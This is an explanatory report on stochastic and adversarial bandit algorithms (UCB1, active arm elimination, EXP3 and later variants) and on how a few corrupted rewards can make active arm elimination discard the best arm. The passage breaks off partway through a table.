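# Why UCB and active arm elimination fail under a few corrupted rewards

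## The bandit problem and the algorithms that assume honest rewards, 1985 to 2006

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and, after each choice, observes only the payoff of the chosen option. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines has to find the one that pays best, and every test pull costs money. Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and Robbins gave it its standard mathematical form in 1952. Online services are now a natural application for bandit algorithms.

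Two of the standard algorithms, UCB (upper confidence bound) and active arm elimination (AAE), assume that each option's payoffs come honestly from a fixed distribution. They do about as well as any algorithm can when that assumption holds, but a number of false payoffs that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds can make either one almost never choose the best option. Both results follow from how few observations the algorithms need before they almost stop exploring.

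The usual example of a bandit problem is choosing which advertisement to show. A website has several ads and room for one. It picks an ad for each visitor and earns money if the visitor clicks, but it never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different ad. If the site always shows the ad with the best record so far, it may settle on a mediocre one that got lucky early on, but if it keeps testing all of them, it wastes visitors on ads that already look poor. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) use the same example in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* and caution that real ad placement is messier, since the pool of ads changes and there may be a cap on how often each one appears.

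### Arms, gaps and regret

Each option is called an arm. There are K arms, and the number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. A reward is a number between 0 and 1; for an ad, it is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In the stochastic version of the problem, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and each play of the arm yields an independent draw from it. An arm's mean is the average of its distribution. Its gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean minus its own.

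One example with fixed numbers will serve throughout. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.9, arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise they pay 0. The horizon is one million rounds. A is therefore the best arm, and B has a gap of 0.4. (No real ad draws clicks from nine visitors in ten, but the large probabilities keep the arithmetic short.)

Regret is the reward lost by not always playing the best arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it as T times the best mean, minus the sum of the means of the arms that the algorithm actually played. A round spent on B costs 0.4 whatever the coin shows, and a round spent on A costs nothing. Grouping the rounds by arm gives the formula on which most of the analysis rests:

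expected regret = sum over arms of (gap of the arm × expected number of plays of the arm)

So to bound the regret it is enough to count how often the algorithm plays inferior arms.

Many authors call this expected quantity pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from a stricter comparison with whichever arm happened to pay most in the run. If two arms each pay 1 with probability 1/2, no choice is wrong and the pseudo-regret is zero. But after a million rounds one arm will have paid more by chance, and a learner will trail it by about 280 on average. This gap grows with the square root of T, so, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, no general bound on regret measured against that arm can beat order √T, while pseudo-regret can stay as low as order ln T. From here on, "regret" means pseudo-regret.

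### The confidence width

An arm's average reward over a few plays can be far from its true mean, and a concentration bound limits the probability of a large error. By the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ exceeds μ by r or more with probability at most e^(−2nr²), and the same limit holds for falling short by r or more. Setting r = √(2 ln T / n) makes the exponent −4 ln T, so the average is off by r or more in either direction with probability at most 2/T⁴. This r is the confidence width, and the arm's confidence interval runs from the average minus r to the average plus r. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays.

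The algorithm decides how often to play an arm based on the arm's past rewards, so the rewards it collects are not a plain sample of fixed size. Slivkins handles this by imagining a tape for each arm with T rewards already written on it, where the j-th play of the arm reads the j-th cell. The bound applies to the first j cells for every j, and the error probabilities over all arms and all j add up to at most 2/T². So with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every average stays within its width of the true mean for the whole run. Slivkins calls this the clean event, and the rest of the proof is algebra that assumes it holds.

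Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, observed that the argument holds under a condition weaker than full independence. It is enough that the expected value of an arm's next reward, given all its past rewards, is still the arm's mean. This is the exact form of the assumption of honest rewards, and a person who tampers with rewards in response to what has happened violates it.

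### Active arm elimination

AAE, which many texts call successive elimination, goes back to Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit*. They worked on a neighbouring question, how many plays it takes to find an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and showed that order (K/ε²) log(1/δ) plays suffice. As a method for keeping regret low, the procedure runs like this:

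1. Mark all K arms as active.
2. Play each active arm once, then update its average and its width.
3. Compare the active arms in pairs. If one average exceeds another by more than the sum of the two widths, drop the arm with the lower average permanently.
4. Go back to step 2 until the horizon. When a single arm is left, play it in every remaining round.

The test in step 3 checks that the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. Some versions prune in batches. For example, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the learner tries every arm m times, drops the clearly poor ones, tries the remaining arms 4m times, and so on.

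Under the clean event, AAE never drops the best arm. The top of the best arm's interval is at or above its true mean, and the bottom of any other arm's interval is at or below that arm's true mean, which is smaller. The best arm's interval therefore cannot lie entirely below another arm's interval.

The algorithm also eliminates inferior arms quickly. While an inferior arm is active, its average is within two widths of the best arm's average. Each average may be off by up to one width, so the gap Δ between the true means is at most four widths. After n plays the width is √(L/n), where L is the logarithmic term, so Δ ≤ 4√(L/n), or n ≤ 16L/Δ². An inferior arm therefore gets at most about log T / Δ² plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret from that arm is of order log T / Δ.

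### UCB1

UCB has an older pedigree. Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence indices in 1985, but computing one generally required the whole sequence of rewards from an arm. Agrawal found simpler indices in 1995 that need only the arm's total reward. Auer and colleagues then turned a variant of Agrawal's rule into UCB1 and proved a bound that holds after any number of rounds, where the earlier results held only in the limit. The procedure is short:

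1. Play each arm once.
2. In round t, compute an index for each arm: its average reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has played that arm.
3. Play the arm with the highest index, update its average, and go on to the next round.

An arm can have a high index because its rewards so far have been high or because it has been played only a few times, and in both cases it is worth trying. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

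Unlike active arm elimination, UCB1 never discards an arm, and *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) compares the two. While an arm goes unplayed, its index rises because ln t keeps growing and the arm's n stays the same. UCB1 therefore eventually plays the arm again, though the waits become very long.

The proof for UCB1 compares indices at the moment of a mistake. Suppose the algorithm plays B although A is better. B's index must then be at least as high as A's. If both averages are within their widths of the truth, A's index is at least A's true mean, while B's index is at most B's true mean plus two of B's widths. Hence Δ ≤ 2√(2 ln t / n), which rearranges to n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ². Once B has had that many plays, UCB1 can choose it only if one of the two averages has strayed outside its width. For any given pair of play counts each of these errors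 has probability at most t⁻⁴, and the sum over all rounds and all possible counts comes to no more than π²/3. Auer and colleagues conclude that the expected number of plays of an inferior arm after T rounds is at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

and the regret from that arm is Δ times as much.

This describes the average over many runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB's regret is usually close to its average, but is of order T with a probability that shrinks only as a power of 1/T. Even honest rewards can be very unlucky, but the proof shows that this is rare.

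A bound of order log T / Δ is large when an arm's gap Δ is tiny, but even playing that arm T times adds only ΔT to the regret. Slivkins combines the two bounds to get a regret of order √(KT log T) for both algorithms, whatever the gaps.

### The limit of what is possible

No algorithm that works on every stochastic problem can beat order log T. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985. Their theorem needs the proviso about "every problem", because a rule that always plays arm A has zero regret whenever A is best and a dreadful record otherwise. So they considered only algorithms that, on every problem in the class, play inferior arms a number of times that grows more slowly than any power of T. For arms that pay 0 or 1, the regret of any such algorithm divided by ln T is, in the limit, at least the sum over inferior arms of

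Δ / kl(μ, μ*), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here μ is the inferior arm's mean and μ* is the best mean. The Kullback-Leibler divergence kl(p, q) measures how easily we can tell from flips of a coin with probability p of heads that the probability is not q. It is small when p and q are close.

The proof, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give for two arms, compares the real problem with an altered one. In the two-arm example, suppose B paid with probability 0.91 instead of 0.5. B would then be the best arm, and a good algorithm would have to play it nearly always. If the algorithm plays B only m times in the real problem, the rewards from those plays are roughly e^(−m·kl) times as likely in the altered problem as in the real one. If m falls short of ln T / kl by some fixed fraction, that factor is larger than 1/T by a power of T. The same low rewards would then occur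 too often in the altered problem, the algorithm would stop playing B in those runs, and its mistakes would add up to a power of T, which the proviso rules out. The algorithm therefore has to play B about ln T / kl times in the real problem, because with fewer plays it would fail in the altered one.

UCB1 matches this limit's order of growth, but its constant is larger. In the two-arm example, 8/Δ² is 50 and 1/kl is about 2. Later variants narrow the difference, and one of them, KL-UCB, attains the Lai-Robbins constant for arms whose rewards are 0 or 1.

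The crudest way to learn from early evidence is explore-then-commit, which plays every arm N times, picks the one with the highest average, and plays it for the rest of the run. Nothing seen after the initial phase can change the choice. Explore-then-commit also has higher regret than AAE or UCB1. A learner that does not know the gap has to set N in advance for the worst case, and Slivkins shows that the best general regret guarantee is then of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. AAE and UCB1 avoid this by using the rewards to determine how long to test, but they still decide early. When the gap is large, the testing phase of AAE takes up a tiny part of the horizon.

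### The two-arm example without corruption

This example runs AAE on arms A and B with the width √(ln(2KT/δ)/n), where δ is the probability of error that the user will tolerate. With K = 2, T = one million and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 19.8. The calculations that follow are this report's own, and they treat A's average as always exactly 0.9 and B's as always exactly 0.5.

At first AAE cannot drop either arm, because two averages between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, and the sum of the widths stays above 1 until each arm has had 80 plays. The sum is 0.63 after 200 plays of each arm and 0.45 after 400, still more than the difference of 0.4 between the averages. At 496 plays of each arm it falls just below 0.4, and AAE drops B. The regret by then is 496 × 0.4, or about 198, and it stops growing because only A is left. In a real run the averages fluctuate, and elimination would typically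 come about 65 plays of each arm earlier or later. Under the clean event, the worst case is 1,981 plays of each arm.

AAE eliminates B after 992 rounds, about a thousandth of the horizon, and plays A for the remaining 999,008 rounds.

In the same arithmetic for explore-then-commit, N is T^(2/3) (ln T)^(1/3), which Slivkins uses to balance the reward lost during testing against the reward lost from a wrong choice.

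| Procedure or bound | Plays of B in a million rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | about 24,000 | about 9,600 |
| AAE, average values | 496 | about 198 |
| UCB1, average values | about 168 | about 67 |
| UCB1, upper bound of Auer and colleagues | at most about 695 | at most about 278 |
| Lai-Robbins limit, as a rough guide | about 27 | about 11 |

UCB1 needs fewer plays of B than AAE mainly because it does not have to play the two arms equally often. A's width soon becomes negligible, so only B's still matters. Only about ten of the 168 plays of B fall in the second half of the run. The Lai-Robbins figure holds in the limit of long horizons, so it is only a rough guide for a million rounds.

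### Corrupted rewards and two kinds of adversary

In online advertising the assumption of honest rewards fails in a familiar way. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a bot that keeps making searches that trigger a certain ad and never clicks on it. The ad's click rate appears to drop, and a competitor's ad takes its place. Most visitors are still real, and their clicks still follow fixed probabilities. To capture this mixture, Lykouris and colleagues set up each round as follows:

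1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm generates a true reward from its distribution.
3. An adversary, who knows the true rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, may replace the rewards with other numbers between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and receives that arm's reward as the adversary left it.

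The corruption level, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary makes to any single arm's reward in that round. Turning one click on A into a non-click adds 1 to C. Changing both arms by 1 in the same round also adds only 1. A change to an arm that the learner then does not play counts in full, although the learner never sees it.

A weak adversary must fix the rewards before the learner draws its arm, as in step 3. A strong adversary sees the drawn arm first and then changes its reward, so every change affects a reward the learner observes. The distinction matters only for learners that randomise. UCB1 and AAE choose their arm deterministically from the history, so a weak adversary who knows the rule can work out which arm they will draw. Lykouris and colleagues make this point about a family of refined UCB algorithms. EXP3 draws its arm at random, so a weak adversary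 has to guess which one it will be.

When rewards can be corrupted, regret can be measured in two ways. One adds up the rewards the learner received, corrupted or not, and compares the total with what the best single arm would have earned on the same corrupted record. The other uses the true rewards for both totals. The right choice depends on the kind of corruption. A fake review does not make a restaurant's food any worse, so diners' losses should be measured in true rewards. But Lykouris and colleagues also mention construction work next door, which temporarily spoils the meal, so the "corrupted" reward is what the diner really gets. True rewards are the natural measure for fraud and spam, and regret below is measured on them unless otherwise stated.

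Whether regret is measured on true or corrupted rewards seldom makes much difference. Switching from one to the other changes the algorithm's total reward by at most C and the total for the arm it is compared with by at most C, so the two regrets differ by at most 2C. In the two-arm example, a learner that plays B in every round has a regret of about 400,000 on true rewards. If the adversary's corruption level is 100, the learner's regret on corrupted rewards differs from that by at most 200.

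## EXP3: learning when rewards may be chosen by an opponent, 1995 to 2002

In the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues, a fixed distribution generates the rewards and an adversary alters some of them. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) uses an older model with no such distribution, in which an opponent decides what every slot machine pays in every round. The paper presents an algorithm, EXP3, whose average reward per round still approaches that of the best single machine. Its practical example is a sender that repeatedly picks one of several routes for data through a network and learns only how well the route it used performed. The routes' performance is unlikely to follow a fixed distribution and may be hard to model.

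Learning from rewards when a few hundred are falsified is a special case of this problem. If an algorithm's guarantee holds for every possible sequence of rewards, it also holds for a sequence that somebody has tampered with.

### The adversarial bandit problem

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), the journal version of the 1995 paper, starts from a table with one column for each of the K arms and one row for each round. The entries can be any numbers between 0 and 1. In each round the learner picks an arm and sees only that arm's entry. An adversary who fills in the whole table beforehand is called oblivious. The 1995 paper also allows an adversary who writes each row after seeing which arms the learner played in earlier rounds. In both cases the row is complete before the learner draws its next arm, as with a weak adversary.

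When an adversary chooses the rewards, the arms have no fixed means, so regret can't be defined against the arm with the highest mean. No learner can reliably match the best arm of each round either. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin in every round to decide which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Over a million rounds, someone who knew the rewards in advance would collect a million, while any learner would collect half a million on average. Regret is therefore usually measured against the single arm with the highest total reward over all rounds. Auer and colleagues call this weak regret. They also prove bounds against sequences that occasionally switch arms, and these bounds get worse as the number of switches grows.

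Both totals come from the same table, so in the corruption setting this is regret on corrupted rewards.

A learner that follows a fixed rule with no randomness cannot reach even this modest target. The adversary runs a copy of the rule to find the arm it will play in the first round, then sets that arm's reward to 0 and every other arm's to 1. It feeds the 0 to the copy to find the next choice, and repeats this for every round. The learner's total reward after T rounds is 0. With two arms, the rewards in each round add up to 1, so the better arm has a total of at least T/2. The regret is therefore at least T/2, or 500,000 over a million rounds. With K arms it is at least (1 − 1/K)T.

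The adversary can do all this before the game starts, because the copy makes the same choices as the learner. The construction applies to UCB1 and AAE, which are both deterministic. However, it uses a lot of corruption, since the adversary sets every row of the table.

Randomising the choice defeats this construction. If the learner picks between two arms with a fair coin, the adversary no longer knows which arm to give the 0, and the learner's expected reward is half the sum of the two arms' rewards. But a learner that always uses a fair coin never favours the better arm. The difficulty is to shift probability towards that arm without becoming predictable too early.

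### How EXP3 works

The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". EXP3 builds on Hedge, which Freund and Schapire designed for an easier problem in which the learner sees the rewards of all the arms after each round. Hedge gives every arm a weight that grows exponentially with the arm's total reward so far, and plays each arm with a probability proportional to its weight. EXP3 sees only one reward per round, so it replaces the totals with estimates. In the 2002 version it has a single parameter, γ, between 0 and 1:

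1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. Set the probability of each arm i to p_i = (1 − γ) × (weight of i / sum of all weights) + γ/K.
3. Draw an arm with these probabilities and receive its reward, x.
4. Set the estimated reward x̂ of the drawn arm to x divided by the probability of drawing it. Set the estimate of every other arm to 0.
5. Multiply each arm's weight by e^(γx̂/K) and go back to step 2 for the next round.

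The division in step 4 is importance weighting. If an arm has a probability of 1/10 and pays 1, its estimate is 10 when the learner draws it and 0 otherwise, which averages out at 1. In general, for an arm with reward x_i and probability p_i,

expected estimate = p_i × (x_i / p_i) + (1 − p_i) × 0 = x_i

This holds however small p_i is, and whatever happened in earlier rounds, as long as x_i was fixed before the learner drew its arm. Adding up an arm's estimates over the rounds gives a total that on average equals the sum of the arm's whole column, including the rounds in which the learner played another arm. In UCB1 and AAE, by contrast, an arm's average changes only when the arm is played.

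The term γ/K in step 2 adds a little uniform exploration, so every arm's probability is at least γ/K. Auer and colleagues explain that without it the algorithm could stop playing a good arm whose early rewards were low and never see the higher rewards that came later. The term also limits the effect of a single lucky draw, because no estimate can exceed K/γ and so one round can multiply a weight by at most e.

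### The regret bound and its proof

Write G for the total reward of the best single arm. Auer and colleagues prove that for any table of rewards

expected regret ≤ (e − 1)γG + K ln K / γ

A larger γ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The total G is at most T, and with γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)) the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ 2√(e − 1) × √(TK ln K) ≤ 2.63 √(TK ln K)

In the two-arm example, √(TK ln K) is about 1,177, so the bound is about 3,100. γ is about 0.0009, so EXP3 picks each arm with probability at least 0.00045 in every round, or about once in 2,200 rounds.

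The proof follows one quantity, the sum of all the weights, and bounds its growth from both sides. The sum starts at K. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of any one arm j, which is e raised to γ/K times the estimated total of j. The logarithm of the growth is therefore at least

(γ/K) × (estimated total of j) − ln K

For the other side, consider a single round. The floor on the probabilities keeps the exponent γx̂/K at or below 1, and for such exponents e^z is at most 1 + z + (e − 2)z². The linear term contributes the most. The average of the estimates over the arms, weighted by their probabilities, is p × (x/p) = x, the reward the learner received. So, apart from small corrections, the sum of the weights can grow quickly only if the learner is collecting reward.

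The correction from the squared term looks dangerous, because an estimate x/p can be huge. But the average weights it by p, and p × (x/p)² = x × (x/p), which is no more than the estimate itself. One of the two divisions by p has cancelled. Combining the two sides gives

learner's total ≥ (1 − γ) × (estimated total of j) − K ln K / γ − (e − 2)(γ/K) × (sum of all the arms' estimated totals)

Taking expectations replaces each estimated total with the true total. The totals of the K arms add up to at most KG, so if j is the best arm, the learner's expected total falls short of G by at most γG + (e − 2)γG + K ln K / γ, which is the bound.

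In 1995 Auer and colleagues used Hedge's guarantee unchanged, without that cancellation, and got a bound of order T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this is about 11,000 in the example, compared with about 1,200 for √(TK ln K).

For any K and T, the 2002 paper constructs rewards on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 (or T/20, if that is smaller), so EXP3's worst-case regret is within a factor of √(ln K) of the best possible, up to a constant. This does not contradict the logarithmic bounds for UCB1 and AAE, because those hold for a fixed gap as T grows, while the gap in this construction shrinks as T grows.

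The choice of γ above requires knowing T, but a variant called EXP3.1 removes this requirement. It runs EXP3 with a γ suited to a guess of the best arm's total reward, and restarts with a guess four times as large whenever the estimated totals grow too large for the current guess. The leading constant in the regret bound rises from 2.63 to 10.5.

### Recovery from early corruption

Suppose a weak adversary sets A's reward to 0 in each of the first 634 rounds of the two-arm example. The next section derives this number, which is how many rounds of the same falsification it takes to make AAE drop A permanently. Without the adversary, A's reward would have been 1 in about 571 of these rounds, so the corruption level is about 571.

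During the attack, A's estimated total stays at 0 while B's grows by 0.5 a round on average, so B leads by about 317 after 634 rounds. The rewards are uncorrupted from then on, and A gains 0.9 a round against B's 0.5. The lead therefore shrinks by 0.4 a round and disappears after about 793 more rounds, though chance moves that point by something like 130 rounds in either direction. EXP3 is then roughly where it started, with the two arms level and 998,573 rounds left.

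The attack also has little initial effect on EXP3. B's lead of 317 in estimated reward makes its weight only about 15% larger than A's, because each unit adds 0.00045 to the exponent. The probability of playing A falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

Longer attacks do more damage, but the recovery time stays proportional to the corruption. The table again uses average values and the same γ.

| Rounds in which A pays 0 | Corruption level | B's lead at the end of the attack | Probability of A at that point | Further rounds until A catches up |
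|---|---|---|---|---|
| 634 | 571 | 317 | 0.46 | 793 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 12,500 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 0.00045 | 125,000 |

In the last row, EXP3 plays A only about once in 2,200 rounds, yet A still catches up. Each time A yields a reward at that probability, its estimated total rises by about 2,200, which makes up for the rounds in which EXP3 did not play it. This makes the estimate very noisy. At that rate, EXP3 plays A only about 56 times in 125,000 rounds, so the actual recovery time can be far from the average.

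The regret bound holds for any table of rewards, so it covers all three attacks, but it bounds regret measured on the corrupted rewards. Converting it to true rewards generally means adding 2C, but adding C is enough here because the adversary changes only A's reward. Regret on true rewards exceeds regret on corrupted rewards only in rounds when the learner plays B, and then by exactly the amount the adversary took from A in that round. For the attack of 634 rounds, the expected regret on true rewards is therefore at most about 3,100 + 570, or 3,670, compared with 400,000 for a learner that played B throughout.

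Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, note that an adversarial algorithm like EXP3 keeps its regret on corrupted rewards at order √T whatever the corruption level. Under a large attack, converting this to regret on true rewards can add much more than the original regret. In the last row of the table, the conversion adds as much as 90,000 to the 3,100 regret on corrupted rewards.

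All of this depends on the adversary fixing A's reward before the draw. An attacker who sees the drawn arm first can defeat EXP3 too, as a later section describes.

### The price when rewards are honest

EXP3 reacts slowly to rewards, which protects it from false ones but also delays its response to true ones. Its regret guarantee in the two-arm example is about 3,100 even if no rewards are corrupted, while AAE's regret in the clean run was 198. Gupta and colleagues call this kind of loss "a heavy price" for robustness.

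The two figures are not directly comparable, because 3,100 is an upper bound for any table and 198 is an estimate for one particular problem. A similar estimate for EXP3, again treating every reward as equal to its average, gives a regret of about 1,700. About 1,540 of this builds up while A's weight is still growing relative to B's. The remaining 180 comes from the uniform exploration, which plays B in about one round in 2,200 until the end. The upper bound of 3,100 can instead be compared with AAE's worst case under the clean event, which was 1,981 plays of B, or a regret of about 790. EXP3 does several times worse on both comparisons.

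The difference grows with the horizon. Over a hundred million rounds, EXP3's bound grows tenfold to about 31,000, while AAE's estimated regret rises from 198 to about 244. But the algorithms perform similarly when the gap between the arms is tiny. If the gap is around √(K/T), which is 0.0014 for two arms and a million rounds, no algorithm can reliably tell the arms apart in time, and UCB1 and EXP3 both have regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

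Some of EXP3's regret on honest rewards comes from its design rather than from robustness itself. Uniform exploration at a rate of order 1/√T is enough to cause regret of order √T on honest rewards. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) points out that this exploration is unnecessary against an oblivious adversary, though at the time nobody knew the regret of the version without it on honest rewards. *Evaluation and Analysis of the Performance of the EXP3 Algorithm* (Seldin, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2013) tested EXP3 on honest rewards, improved the analysis for that case and found a modification with logarithmic regret there. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (Seldin and Lugosi, 2017) then showed that EXP3++, a descendant of EXP3, has regret of order (ln T)²/Δ per inferior arm on honest rewards and keeps a guarantee of order √(TK ln K) on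 arbitrary ones. For moderately contaminated rewards, however, its analysis gives only the second bound.

### Guarantees for a single run

EXP3's bound holds on average over its own random draws, but a single run can be much worse. The estimate x/p can have variance up to about 1/p, and p can be as low as order 1/√T. Over T rounds, the variance of the learner's total can reach order T^(3/2), so the regret in an unlucky run might be of order T^(3/4).

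Auer and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, EXP3.P, which adds a bonus to every arm's estimate in each round. The bonus is inversely proportional to the arm's probability, so it is largest for the arms whose estimates are least reliable. The weights then depend on an upper confidence bound for each arm's total, much as UCB1 uses one for each arm's mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

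4√(KT ln(KT/δ)) + 4√((5/3)KT ln K) + 8 ln(KT/δ)

For the two-arm example with δ = 0.01, this bound is about 31,000, ten times the bound on EXP3's average regret. It is about as large as T^(3/4) at a million rounds, so its slower growth makes it smaller only over longer horizons. Neu later obtained tighter high-probability bounds in *Explore no more* by using a simpler way of estimating losses, which he called implicit exploration.

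## How a few false rewards eliminate the best arm, 2012 to 2018

Choosing between UCB1 and EXP3 means guessing whether the rewards will be stochastic or adversarial. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2012), Bubeck and Slivkins asked whether one algorithm could do nearly as well as both, with regret of about order log T on stochastic rewards and about order √T on arbitrary ones. They noted that UCB1 can have regret of order T when an adversary sets the rewards, but their adversary could set every reward in the run. They left the case where rewards are adversarial only during a few short intervals for later work. In 2018, researchers showed that a single very short interval is enough to make AAE eliminate the best arm.

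### Honest, hostile or mildly contaminated rewards

The 2012 algorithm, SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal), starts by assuming that the rewards are honest and keeps checking. Its simplified version, for two arms and an oblivious adversary, has three phases:

1. Play the two arms with equal probability until their estimated averages differ by more than a threshold of order log T / √t, where t is the current round.
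2. Concentrate on the arm that looks better, but play the other with probability τ/(2t), where τ is the number of rounds the first phase took. After each round, check that the difference between the arms is still roughly what it was, and that each arm's plain average agrees with its importance-weighted average.
3. If a check fails, switch to EXP3.P for the rest of the run.

Over a whole run, the extra plays in phase 2 total about (τ/2) ln(T/τ), few enough to keep regret on uncorrupted rewards at a power of log T. Bubeck's later retrospective, *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019), explains that these plays are needed because an adversary might be hiding non-stochastic behaviour in an arm that seems bad, and the algorithm can find out only by playing that arm.

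Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, brought the regret on honest rewards down to order log T / Δ per inferior arm. Their algorithm, SAPO, is an elimination procedure much like AAE, except that it goes on testing the arms it has evicted:

1. When an arm's average is clearly too low, evict it and record its average and its estimated gap.
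2. Keep playing the evicted arm occasionally, in phases. The probability of playing it is inversely proportional to the length of the phase, so a long phase contains about as many plays of the arm as a short one.
3. If a phase passes without a suspicious result, make the next one twice as long. If the arm's rewards stray too far from the recorded average, count one alarm, end the phase and halve the length of the next, though never below the starting length.
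4. After a number of alarms of order log T, switch to EXP3.P.

With so few plays per phase, each test has a constant chance of a false alarm and a constant chance of missing a real change, so SAPO waits for many alarms before it switches. Other tests monitor the arms it has not evicted.

SAO and SAPO would both survive the attack on AAE described below, because their guarantees of about order √T hold for any rewards. If a burst of false rewards made A look worse than B, they would still play A occasionally. Once A's rewards recovered, the checks would either fail and trigger the switch or allow only a limited loss. But the switch is irreversible, so after a few hundred false rewards, the algorithm may spend the rest of a million-round run treating every reward as if it came from an opponent. Gupta and colleagues criticize this whole line of work for treating nearly honest data as fully adversarial.

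*One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (Seldin and Slivkins, 2014) also covers a case between the two. It adds a separate exploration rate for each arm to EXP3, which gives the first version of EXP3++. This algorithm keeps regret at a power of log T even when an adversary contaminates some observations, provided that on average the contamination reduces the gap Δ by no more than half. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) restates the condition as a limit on counts, where the adversary may have changed at most tΔ/4 observations of each arm by round t. Each change moves a reward by at most 1, so the changes can lower the best arm's average over all t rounds by at most Δ/4 and raise the other arm's by at most Δ/4, which together reduce the gap by at most half.

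This limit applies at every round t, so it is very strict at the start. In the two-arm example Δ/4 is 0.1, so the adversary cannot change any rewards before round 10. By round 634 it may have changed 63 of A's rewards, a fifth of what the attack on AAE needs by then. Over the full million rounds it may change 100,000 rewards per arm, but it cannot make those changes early. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the condition excludes almost all corruption in the early stages of learning.

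*Towards Optimal Adaptive Wireless Communications in Unknown Environments* (2015), which adapts EXP3++ to wireless communication, partly avoids this problem by applying the limit only after the first τ rounds. This adds a term of up to Δτ to the regret bound. By round 3,170 the limit allows 317 false rewards, so setting τ to 3,170 would allow the whole attack and add about 1,270 to the bound. But the same term contains a waiting time of at least e^(4/Δ²) rounds. For a gap of 0.4 that is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which makes the bound useless for a run of a million rounds. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) removed a similar exponential constant, but only for uncorrupted rewards.

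Gupta and colleagues describe two other models from 2018 that corrupt rounds at random. Kapoor and colleagues assume that each round is contaminated independently with a fixed probability, and Altschuler and colleagues let an outlier distribution replace the rewards in randomly chosen rounds. These are reasonable models of faulty sensors or recording errors, but not of a saboteur who chooses which rounds to corrupt.

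### The attack on active arm elimination

Lykouris and colleagues dropped the restriction on timing and limited only the total amount of corruption. They observed that an adversary can make AAE eliminate the best arm by corrupting the first O(log T) steps, a number that grows in proportion to log T. AAE never plays an eliminated arm again, so it cannot recover. They cover this in two sentences, but the derivation is short enough to give in full.

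The figures from here on are worked arithmetic on average values, not results from a paper. As in the clean run, A's honest average is exactly 0.9 and B's is exactly 0.5, and the width after n plays is √(L/n) with L = ln(2KT/δ) = 19.8. While both arms are active they have the same number of plays, and so equal widths. If their averages differ by d, AAE drops the lower one as soon as d exceeds the sum of the two widths:

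d > 2√(L/n), or n > 4L/d²

With honest rewards, d is the true gap of 0.4, and AAE drops B after 496 plays of each arm. If the adversary sets A's reward to 0 every time AAE plays A, then A's average is 0, B's is 0.5, and d is 0.5. The formula gives n > 16L, and AAE drops A, the better arm, after 317 plays of each arm. This is sooner than it would have dropped B with honest rewards, because the false gap of 0.5 is larger than the true gap of 0.4.

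The attack ends after 634 rounds, having used 317 false rewards, or 0.03% of the million rounds. The corruption level is about 285, because A's reward would have been 0 anyway in about 32 of the 317 rounds. AAE has played B 317 times by then, and it plays B in all of the remaining 999,366 rounds. The regret is 999,683 × 0.4, or about 399,900, compared with 198 in the clean run.

B's average varies by chance from run to run, which typically makes AAE drop A about 35 plays earlier or later. This hardly matters to an adversary who can watch the run, because it can keep zeroing A's rewards until AAE stops playing A. That takes at most 714 false rewards, as long as B's average stays within its confidence width of 0.5.

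The number of false rewards the adversary needs depends on the horizon T only through the logarithm in L, so each tenfold increase in T adds about 37. At one billion rounds, the adversary needs about 428 false rewards, less than half a millionth of the rounds, and the regret is about 400 million.

Adding arms does not protect AAE much either. With ten arms, of which B is the second best, L rises to 21.4 and the adversary needs 343 false rewards to eliminate the best arm. AAE then identifies B as the best of the other nine.

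### Which rewards to falsify

The adversary could reverse the order of the arms by setting every reward from A to 0, setting every reward from B to 1, or doing both.

| Falsified rewards | Averages of A and B | Plays of each arm until AAE drops A | Corruption level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always pays 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 317 | about 285 |
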